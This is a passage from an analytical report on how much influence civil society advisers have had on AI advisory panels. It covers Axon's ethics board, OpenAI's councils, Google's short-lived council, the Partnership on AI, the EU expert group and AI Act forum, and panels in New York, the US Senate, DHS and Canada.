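In a later report, former members set out the majority's reasons. Policing Project lists the risks that officers would abuse the weapon, use force more often, and deploy the weapon disproportionately against Black and other marginalised communities. The majority acknowledged that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but thought some police agencies would not enforce them. The board had also worked out conditions in case Axon went ahead anyway, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that local lawmakers authorise any use.

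Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, where they would work with cameras streaming live video. The board had never evaluated this use, and it had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Barry Friedman, the Policing Project's founder and the board's former chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation the operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*).

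Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one person who resigned had probably supported it. The resignations were a protest at how Axon had treated the board as well as at the drone. In their statement, the members said they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they objected that it had now bypassed its commitment to consult them.

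Axon paused the project the same day. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Smith said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation. He called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. That is a weak reply about the original pilot, which the members had discussed for over a year. It is also an odd reply about the school plan, since Axon could have heard their questions by consulting them first.

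The resignations probably caused the pause. Axon had pressed on after the private vote, and Smith was still defending the plan to reporters after the board publicly rebuked it. He stopped only when most of the board left. But Friedman thought Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years, even on its best timeline. Pausing a product that early gives up little, and Axon could resume the work once attention faded.

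### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup reports that an Axon executive vice-president led it, although the company called it independent. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, not the whole product line. The Markup found no public reports from the council in 2023, but Axon later published a year-end report for that year.

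Axon also remained interested in armed drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. When a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, Axon replied that the drones could save lives. It estimated that police could probably have used one instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it examined. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. A spokesperson said the work was at an early stage and that Axon had no such product for sale.

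Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could detect anyone on watch lists of about 7,000 people. Up to 50 officers took part, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The officers received no alerts on duty, and trained staff were to check any matches afterwards. Alberta's privacy commissioner raised concerns about accuracy, and her office received the police's privacy assessment only on the day the police announced the trial.

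Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports Axon's defence of the trial, which Smith described as "early-stage field research". He also said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. Read literally, his promise was only not to sell face matching for the time being, so the trial did not break it. But Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so by its own account the technology still failed the board's test of working equally well for everyone.

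Axon could reasonably answer that a trial is how you find out whether a system works. Friedman agreed that a pilot could be a great idea, but said this one lacked transparency and accountability, and he wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. The old board had said it would reconsider the question if the technology improved, but by 2025 the board no longer existed, so Axon could decide for itself whether the technology had improved enough.

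### OpenAI's council and the erotic chat mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Most members are academics who study mental health, child development or people's use of technology, and one works for a non-profit concerned with AI and children. They serve as individual experts and do not represent organisations such as rights groups or parents' associations, so OpenAI can't fairly present their participation as civil society's consent.

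OpenAI gave its advisory council no power to make decisions. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says members will advise and pose questions, and that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI credits some members with earlier advice on its parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word alerts telling parents a teenager may be in distress. That influence looks useful, but it concerned how to build a feature the company had already chosen.

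Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, although the company had already told them it planned to go ahead. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

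OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. By then the council was one of several sources of pressure.

| Source of pressure | Objection or problem | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The council | Emotional dependence; access by minors | OpenAI kept working on the feature after the January objection, but later promised research on emotional attachment |
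| Staff | Compulsive use, increasingly extreme content, poor fit with OpenAI's mission | OpenAI cited internal concerns when it postponed the launch |
| Investors | Risk to the company's reputation for "relatively small upside" | The Next Web thinks this may have been decisive |
| Age checks | The system at one point took about 12% of minors for adults | OpenAI cited technical challenges |
| Model training | Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out | Engineers found the feature harder to build than they had expected |

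The age-check problem was serious enough by itself to delay a launch. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so an error rate of 12% would have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The council had raised the same problem in its second objection, though without a figure. Its members may have been right about the danger even if their advice was not the reason OpenAI stopped.

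The Journal revealed the council's objection after the early March postponement, so publicity about it can't have caused that delay. At that point OpenAI still said the feature was coming. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that by 25 March the company had no release date and wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The leak may have contributed to this change by making the reputational risk more vivid to investors. But OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so investors had little need for the council to point out the danger.

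OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature even without the council. Its promise to research emotional attachment matches the members' main worry and is the best sign that their advice had some effect. But staff had raised similar concerns, and a company that wants to shelve a feature can always say it needs more research.

Since then it has been hard to tell what the council does. Engadget counted eight members, while a June 2026 version of OpenAI's page lists six without explaining the difference. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had found safeguards in OpenAI's product for teenagers failing to work as promised. Protecting teenagers is part of the council's remit. Without seeing the council's advice, outsiders can't tell whether its members gave good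 advice that OpenAI ignored or were never asked about these safeguards.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

Another OpenAI body came closer to representing civil society. In April 2025 the company recruited a commission to advise on the future of its controlling nonprofit. The members included Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour organiser, and Robert Ross, who had led a large Californian health foundation and later joined the well-being council.

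OpenAI needed the commission's good reputation at the time. It wanted to restructure its business and remove the nonprofit's control, which required approval from California's attorney general. A week earlier, nonprofit and labour groups had petitioned him to stop the plan. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, argued that the commission could help strengthen OpenAI's credibility. The timing makes this plausible, although it doesn't show how the members would behave once appointed.

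The commission's members took some care over their independence. Newsday reports that they chose early on not to deal with Altman at all. Over three months they heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) admitted in its July report that some communities had been sceptical of the commission itself because of a long history of "symbolic inclusion".

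The commission recommended keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control and protecting the nonprofit from interference by the business. It also proposed an emergency fund for community groups, ways for people to register dissent, and an independently written public report card after a year. The recommendations were not binding. In its response, OpenAI's board thanked the members and called their work "valuable input", but did not commit to any particular recommendation. The company soon announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, which resembles the proposed emergency fund.

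OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, found "substantial improvements" that met many of its demands, though far from all. It had made those demands in a letter on 12 May, two months before the commission reported. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had legal power over the outcome, and the commission had none. So it's hard to credit the commission with more than adding support to a campaign already under way.

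The commission seems to have gained rather little on independence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reports that the new OpenAI Foundation, with assets of roughly $130 billion, shares all but one of its board members with the company. Directors can serve two bodies conscientiously, but these directors must now protect the nonprofit from interference by a business that nearly all of them also oversee.

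### Google's nine-day council

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and abolished it on 4 April. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness. Members were to speak for themselves, not their institutions, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

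Google's AI ethics council first drew objections over its members. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on gay and transgender people, according to Time. AFP's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that the presence of a drone company's chief executive revived worries about military uses of AI. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within a week. He said the council was not the "right forum" for him to work on these ethical questions, Mobile World Live reports. Google then said the council couldn't function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

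The council damaged Google's reputation, which Google may have hoped it would protect. The case provides almost no evidence about whether Google would have taken the council's advice, because the council never gave any. It does show that a company's staff can have more leverage than its advisers. Google needed its engineers, and employee protests had forced it to back away from a military contract a year earlier.

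The dispute also complicates the idea of a civil society seat. A think tank such as Heritage formally counts as civil society, so James arguably had as good a claim to such a seat as a digital rights campaigner. Google may have invited her to show political balance. A company that appoints every member itself has to defend each choice, and it can't say that an outside group chose the member.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

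Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a membership body, rather than a company board, to work with researchers and campaigners on good practice. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined in about 2019 hoping to influence companies' behaviour, and resigned in October 2020.

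In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role". It had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed so radically that their joint publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted a ban on face recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

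Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time, that the organisation had run programmes for only two years, and that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" as a result (VentureBeat, 2020). She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes, but declined to name companies when describing the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. Her claim could be true, but Access Now had no way to show its supporters that its time in the Partnership had achieved anything.

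The Partnership's non-profit majority also helped civil society less than it might appear, because a body that seeks consensus can't endorse a ban while its members include Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of face recognition. Both companies announced temporary halts to police sales in June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence. Outside pressure seems to have moved them on a question where the Partnership took no position.

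Membership in the Partnership didn't stop the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation from leading or supporting campaigns for bans. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had also signed the 2018 letter to Axon's board. For Access Now, the main drawback of membership was probably the staff time it took. Access Now wrote in its letter that more governments were becoming open to bans, and that it wanted to put its effort where it would have the most impact.

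### How the terms compare

| Body | Written duty to consult | Right to publish | Control over appointments | Cost to the company of a resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's board | Yes, on new technology with substantial ethical risks | Its own reports; members could discuss a technology once it was public | Axon at first, then largely the board | High for a few days, when nine left together |
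| OpenAI's council | None announced, though it has regular meetings | None announced | OpenAI | Probably high, given the lawsuits over users' deaths |
| OpenAI's commission | None beyond the single report | Its report came out in full | OpenAI | Probably high while attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring |
| Google's council | None announced beyond four meetings | Google planned to publish a summary | Google | Hard to separate from the staff revolt |
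| Partnership on AI | None that led companies to consult systematically, by Access Now's account | Members could campaign separately; staff wrote the joint papers | Organisations joined as members | Low, with more than 100 members |

Axon announced the school drones despite a written duty to consult its advisory board. Because the duty was in writing, the members could point to a specific broken promise, which journalists and shareholders can understand more easily than a disagreement about ethics. OpenAI had published no similar commitment to its council, so Altman did not break one when he announced the erotic mode on the day the company introduced its advisers.

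The right to publish made a bigger difference. Axon's former members could explain their vote in detail, including the safeguards they would have demanded, because the technology was already public. The well-being council's objection reached the public through a leak, two months after members made it. OpenAI has written better terms for other outsiders. In November 2026 it began letting four outside research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. Rules may be easier to write for those assessors' technical work than for general advice, but an advisory council could also have a rule on publication.

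Control over appointments may have affected how willing members were to resign. Axon's board had helped choose its own members for several years by 2022, when three-quarters of them resigned together. If the chief executive had chosen every member, the board might have split. This is a guess from one case, but Axon put an executive in charge of the next council, which suggests that it wanted closer control.

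Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts the failures at Google and Axon with more encouraging examples, such as a DeepMind review committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind's committee and Microsoft's equivalent are largely internal, so they offer little evidence about what outside critics can achieve. Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings are binding, is a better counterexample.

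When advisers resign, the harm to the company fades quickly if it can find new ones. Axon had a replacement council within about three months. The Markup found that by 2023 Axon's website no longer had the old board's reports or operating principles, and their former web address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drone. The Policing Project had kept copies of the board's work, so the public could still read what Axon had promised.

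## What do governments do with the advice of their AI panels?

Governments publish more of their panels' advice than companies do, so outsiders can often compare what a panel recommended with what became law. Few governments promise to follow the advice. The EU and New York City both stated in writing that they didn't have to follow it, though the EU later used much of what its panel wrote.

### The red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

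The European Commission created its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. Under the Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, neither document would bind the Commission to any particular follow-up.

Officials planned for up to 30 members but appointed 52. Thierry Breton told the European Parliament that the final membership, after some replacements, was 23 people from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022). EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that, according to internal documents, the Commission first intended to include more civil society experts and fewer company representatives. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because one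 of its member unions gave one up. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, was a member at the start but had left by October 2018.

The best-known dispute was over whether the guidelines should contain red lines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who represented European universities, was assigned to draft them with Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops. Their list of red lines included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

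Metzinger says the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The guidelines the group published in April 2019 contained "critical concerns" instead of red lines.

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account. She said the head of DigitalEurope, a lobby group for technology companies, made sure the term was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment. Metzinger (2019) had already written, in slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, before the guidelines were published, that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Pachl and Metzinger were both on the losing side, and the companies might have argued that banning a technology is a job for lawmakers. But nobody seems to dispute that the red lines were in the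 draft and that industry wanted them out.

Academics as well as companies threatened to leave. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi said they would withdraw over a passage on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. The passage was reduced to a footnote. The Commission wanted a text the whole group could support, so a credible threat to leave gave a member something close to a veto.

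The main civil society members publicly backed the guidelines. In a joint press release, Access Now (2019) and the consumer bodies ANEC and BEUC supported them but stressed that they could only be a first step. Metzinger was harsher. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on their subject, so the Commission could quote praise from him too.

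Under the group's rules, members who voted against a report or abstained could attach a document giving their reasons. They could do this only when the group held a vote, and it normally worked by consensus. Metzinger and Pachl took their objections to journalists instead.

### How much of the group's work reached the AI Act?

Some of the red lines returned within three months, in the policy recommendations the group published in June 2019. Pachl and the head of DigitalEurope had been jointly responsible for drafting them. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that the experts spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens. They were less firm on other issues. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) describes the proposed limits on emotion-tracking technology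 as "maddeningly vague" and notes that much of the document only asked for further study.

Industry members accepted a ban on scoring citizens but not strict limits on emotion tracking, possibly because the ban mainly restrains governments, while the limits would have hurt companies that sell the technology. No record of the negotiations confirms this explanation.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers three of the four subjects on Metzinger's list:

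| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Leaves military AI outside its scope |
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Identification by face recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious |

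This may be partly a delayed victory for Metzinger, but others were pushing for the same things. In January 2021, three months before proposing the Act, the Commission received an open letter from a coalition of groups, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (EDRi, 2021). EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a network of digital rights groups. Members of the European Parliament also pressed for bans and later won wider ones. It's hard to claim more for the expert group than that it probably made prohibitions easier to propose, since the Commission could point to 52 experts, half of them from business, who had supported some.

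The group's influence on the Act's ordinary requirements is easier to trace. Its guidelines had listed seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. EUobserver found five of them in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission explained in a footnote that it had left out environmental and social well-being because it was "too vague for a legal act". All seven appear in the recitals of the final Act, which name the expert group and encourage companies to consider its principles voluntarily.

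Even this evidence has a weakness, because the Commission might have arrived at the principles of transparency and human oversight without any expert group. Klöver and Fanta observe that the guidelines repeated much of what existing ethics checklists recommended. The group's contribution was detail on how to apply such principles.

In 2020 some members thought their work had achieved almost nothing. In February the Commission published a White Paper on its plans for regulating AI. Two months later, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that officials had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and hadn't even sent members a copy. The White Paper also left out the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. The two concluded that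 the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

That verdict looks premature in light of the 2021 proposal, but it was reasonable at the time because the Commission had no duty to tell panel members what it was doing with their work.

### New York's task force had nothing to study

New York City created its task force on automated decision systems in place of a stronger measure. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that the city publish the source code of the algorithms its agencies used. Technology companies objected that this could expose trade secrets, and some policy experts feared that people would use the code to game the benefits system. InfoQ (2018) reports that the council dropped the requirement and set up a task force to study the matter.

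Under the law, Local Law 49 of 2018, the task force was to recommend how the city should identify such systems, deal with any harm they caused and let the public review them. In January 2018, civil society groups advised the mayor, Bill de Blasio, on whom to appoint in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2018), a legal institute in New York. The task force he announced in May combined city officials with academics, technologists and advocates.

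The task force's outside members wanted to know which systems the city was using but didn't find out. City officials told a council hearing in April 2019 that they couldn't identify a single system for the task force to examine in detail, according to a news article carried by techyes. Some members publicly accused the city of denying them information and turning the task force into a publicity exercise. Jeff Thamkittikasem, a co-chair from the mayor's office, testified at the same hearing that members hadn't agreed on what an automated decision system was, according to an article reposted by Smith Forensic (2019).

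The dispute about the definition can't really explain why the city offered the task force no systems to study. Local Law 49 already contained a definition. It was very broad, and a city official could fairly worry that it covered a lot of ordinary office software. But a task force can study ten obviously important systems, such as those that assign pupils to schools, without deciding whether a spreadsheet counts.

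Secrecy probably explains more. The police department often withholds information, citing public safety, and the companies that supply these systems weren't used to disclosing how the systems worked. The council had asked the task force to recommend transparency but hadn't given it the power to obtain information.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) stated in its November report that its recommendations were advisory and that the law did not require the city or its agencies to follow them. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* adds that the task force found no quick answers on fairness and accountability, or even on how to define automated decision systems. Mayor de Blasio created a new post for an officer to oversee the city's use of algorithms.

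Members who worked for the city praised the appointment. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist on the task force, who was more guarded and acknowledged that these systems are difficult to manage and oversee. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said the mayor and the city only wanted "to seem like they did something".

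*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) is a shadow report that a coalition of critics published in December 2019, with Richardson as editor. Outsiders or dissatisfied participants write shadow reports as alternatives to official ones. The coalition wrote this one in anticipation of the official report, and it is not a formal review of that report, Richardson explains. Dozens of organisations and individuals endorsed it, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League. They repeatedly objected that the task force had done too little to involve the public, Nonprofit Quarterly reports.

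Richardson also said the city should use its purchasing power as leverage. This was a practical answer to the problem the task force had failed to solve, because a large customer can refuse to buy software from a company that won't explain it.

A 2022 city law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, which gives the public roughly the list that the task force lacked. The task force's failure may have helped show why the law was needed. If so, its members had more effect through their complaints about the process than through their recommendations.

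### The Senate's forums and their shadow report

Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties invited different guests to each of the nine closed sessions of the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums. The guests included company executives, union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics. They advised the senators but wrote no joint text that they could sign or dissent from.

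The four senators themselves wrote the US Senate's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was published on 15 May and suggested questions for the Senate's committees to take up. Its best-known proposal was $32 billion of public spending on AI research and development. The AI Now Institute, which had wanted rules requiring companies to show their products were safe before releasing them, called the Senate's long list of proposals "no substitute for enforceable law".

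Tech Policy Press found civil society reactions to the roadmap "almost uniformly negative". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, was among the milder critics. Its president, Chris Lewis, hoped that the forums had left senators better informed about AI, but the group thought the roadmap played down or left out important public interests.

Five days later, critics published a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen organisations contributed to it, including AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC (2024) says 53 organisations and advocates released it. According to Axios (2024), they described the Senate's process as closed and heavily lobbied, and asked that any future roadmap begin with civil society and give "meaningful power" to representatives of affected communities.

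A coalition that size can't easily write and approve a report in five days, and EPIC says the report drew on a decade of research and advocacy. The critics had probably done most of the work before they saw the roadmap, as Richardson's coalition had in New York. Preparing early lets critics publish a shadow report while journalists are still writing about the official one. But a report written this way can't respond to the official text in detail, which makes it easier for officials to ignore.

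Schumer replied to his critics that the roadmap was meant only to inform the committees. Lawfare quotes his hope that they would produce bipartisan legislation "before the end of the year". Congress passed no major AI law in 2024, so the legislation that companies favored wasn't enacted either. The groups that wanted binding rules got none after months of taking part in the process, while companies that wanted to avoid regulation got the outcome they wanted.

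### A US board that lasted nine months

The Department of Homeland Security launched its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Thirteen of the 22 founding members ran companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Five came from civil rights groups or other nonprofits, among them Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The other four were an academic and three public officials.

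The board left one document, a voluntary framework on who should be responsible for what when infrastructure operators use AI. The department developed it with the board and published it in November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. The acting secretary said the aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Reuters. In a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss these advisers before replacements were ready.

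The board formally existed for another seven weeks. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists it among the bodies the department abolished in March. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), this followed a presidential order to find unnecessary committees.

The chief executives lost their seats on the same day, so these dismissals don't show hostility to civil rights advice in particular. But losing a seat does the most harm to members who have no other route to officials, and most of the civil rights groups had far fewer ways to reach the new administration than the companies did.

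### The AI Act's advisory forum

The EU wrote its newest panel, the AI Act's advisory forum, into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, the forum advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The Commission appoints the members, who must represent a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests. They serve for two years, elect two co-chairs and publish an annual report.

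The forum may write opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board. Article 67 doesn't mention opinions written on the forum's own initiative, and it doesn't oblige anybody to reply. But the Commission must consult the forum when preparing requests for technical standards and when drafting its own specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). This could matter a great deal to rights groups, because much of what the Act means in practice will depend on those standards.

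Applications to the forum closed in September 2025, and the Commission then gave no further updates. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, to ask about the forum's status. In the letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), they said that officials had not properly answered several earlier requests. They added that, without the forum, groups needed contacts in Brussels to be heard, and that small organisations could not plan staff time around a body with no start date.

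ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) lists what the forum missed in the first half of the year because of the delay, including work on guidelines for banned and high-risk systems and the negotiation of the "omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that the CEOs' group met Ursula von der Leyen in late April. Within a week, the EU institutions were moving towards a deal that postponed the rules on high-risk systems by 16 months. The meeting can't have prompted the omnibus, which the Commission had proposed the previous November, but the executives got to speak to the Commission's president while the official forum still had no members.

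On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced the forum's 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. ECNL, which has a seat, counted 36 from organisations registered as non-profit and objected that only a fifth of the places had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest. That share is still larger than the 12% civil society had in the final expert group of 2018. ECNL's figure also doesn't prove that the Commission broke the rule on balance, because academics count as non-commercial too.

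The members first met on 19 June and met again on 16 November. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that they adopted rules of procedure and elected their co-chairs. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, who represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata, who represents the commercial side. Lázaro Cabrera's group, a rights organisation that signed the April letter, now helps to lead the forum.

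Officials also presented topics on which they might want advice, such as AI companions and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Both are sensible subjects, but the AI Office chose them. ECNL asked in July whether the Commission would treat the forum as "box-ticking", and two meetings are too few to tell.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Canada announced its AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025, as part of a 30-day "national sprint" to shape a new AI strategy. The government's *AI Strategy Task Force* page describes the members as experts from industry, academia and civil society who would consult their networks on set themes, such as research and talent, and then make recommendations. A public survey ran at the same time.

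More than 160 organisations and experts protested in an open letter. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* makes three demands: a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. In the copy published by PEN Canada, the signatories object to leading questions and to the absence of human rights and civil liberties representatives from the task force. The government could still truthfully say it had included civil society, since the term covers many organisations that don't work on rights.

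Citizen Lab (2025) reports that the signatories refused to validate the consultation, which they called a "facade for manufacturing consent", and said they would hold their own. They did so, calling it the People's Consultation on AI. In *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, complained that the government had allowed only 30 days for comment, so the groups had apparently not won their extension. It also complained that the government was using AI to assess the answers.

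Other Canadian organisations, including the Ontario Nonprofit Network and the Centre for Social Innovation, asked for a separate council to represent civil society and communities, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. Such a council could give communities more opportunity to contribute than a few seats on the task force, but its advice would be easier to ignore. The campaign became public only as the consultation was ending, which left the minister, Evan Solomon, little time to act on it within the sprint.

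### Why did some advice leave a trace?

The EU expert group had more influence than the American panels, even though the Commission, like the American recipients, had no duty to respond to the advice it received. The Commission's directorate for digital policy convened the group and also drafted the AI Act, so the officials who needed text for the law already had the group's advice. Schumer's roadmap, by contrast, had to pass through several committees whose members hadn't written it.

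A duty to respond could still have helped. In 2020 the Commission would have had to tell Metzinger and Coeckelbergh which of their proposals it was still considering. New York would have had to give a reason for every system it kept from the task force, and the council could have challenged a bad reason.

A panel's need for access to information depends on its task. The EU experts could write general principles from what they already knew. New York's task force had to examine particular systems that only the city and its suppliers could describe, so withholding that information was enough to stop it. The AI Act's forum will do both kinds of work. It can discuss AI companions using public research, but it can't judge how well the AI Office enforces the Act unless officials show it what they have done.

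Good timing seems to have helped the EU experts most. They finished their recommendations in June 2019 and addressed part of them to the next Commission, which took office that December under a president who had promised early legislation on AI. The Senate roadmap appeared six months before a general election. The forum's members arrived just after the institutions had agreed on the omnibus, when advice on it was of little use.

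A change of government can help a panel or end it. The Homeland Security board was especially vulnerable because the department had created it by choice and could abolish it with a notice. Only a new EU law could abolish the AI Act's forum, but the forum still started late, and the Commission can neglect it by requesting few opinions or not answering those it receives. The forum writes its own annual report, and nothing in Article 67 stops it from listing there each piece of advice it gave and what the Commission did with it.

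## Why do groups complain both of being excluded and of being used?

Civil society groups protest when organisers leave them out of official AI processes, but also when organisers use their presence to make a process look respectable. These complaints seem contradictory, and an organiser could fairly ask what the groups want, since the access they demand also exposes them to co-optation.

The two complaints are consistent if the groups object to the organiser's control over the terms of entry. The organiser usually decides who comes, which rooms they may enter, whether anyone pays their fares and who counts as a representative. It can therefore invite six groups, keep them away from the drafting and announce that it consulted civil society. In doing so, it also uses the reputation of hundreds of other groups that had no part in the process.

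### Four kinds of exclusion

People use the word "exclusion" for at least four problems. In each, the organiser can still claim that civil society took part.

| Kind of exclusion | Example | What the organiser can still say |
|---|---|---|
| No invitation | Many of the groups that wrote to the British government before the Bletchley summit | Civil society attended |
| No entry to the room where decisions are made | Civil society on the fourth day of the New Delhi summit | Civil society had its own sessions |
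| No means to attend | A group that can't pay for flights, get visas, work in English or spare the staff | The process was open to everyone |
| No say over who represents civil society | An advisory board whose members the company picks | Civil society has a seat |

Closed meetings, a lack of travel money and difficulty getting visas need different remedies. An organiser can fix one of these problems, publicise the fix and leave the others alone.

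Some groups may complain whatever an organiser does, because a grievance attracts attention and donations. One way to identify them is to check whether a group has said what terms it would accept. The groups that complained most prominently about the Council of Europe's AI treaty had stated their terms.

### Outside the drafting group at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. A preparatory committee worked from 2019 to 2021 on what such a treaty might contain. Civil society observers took part in all its meetings and made substantial progress, according to a critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023).

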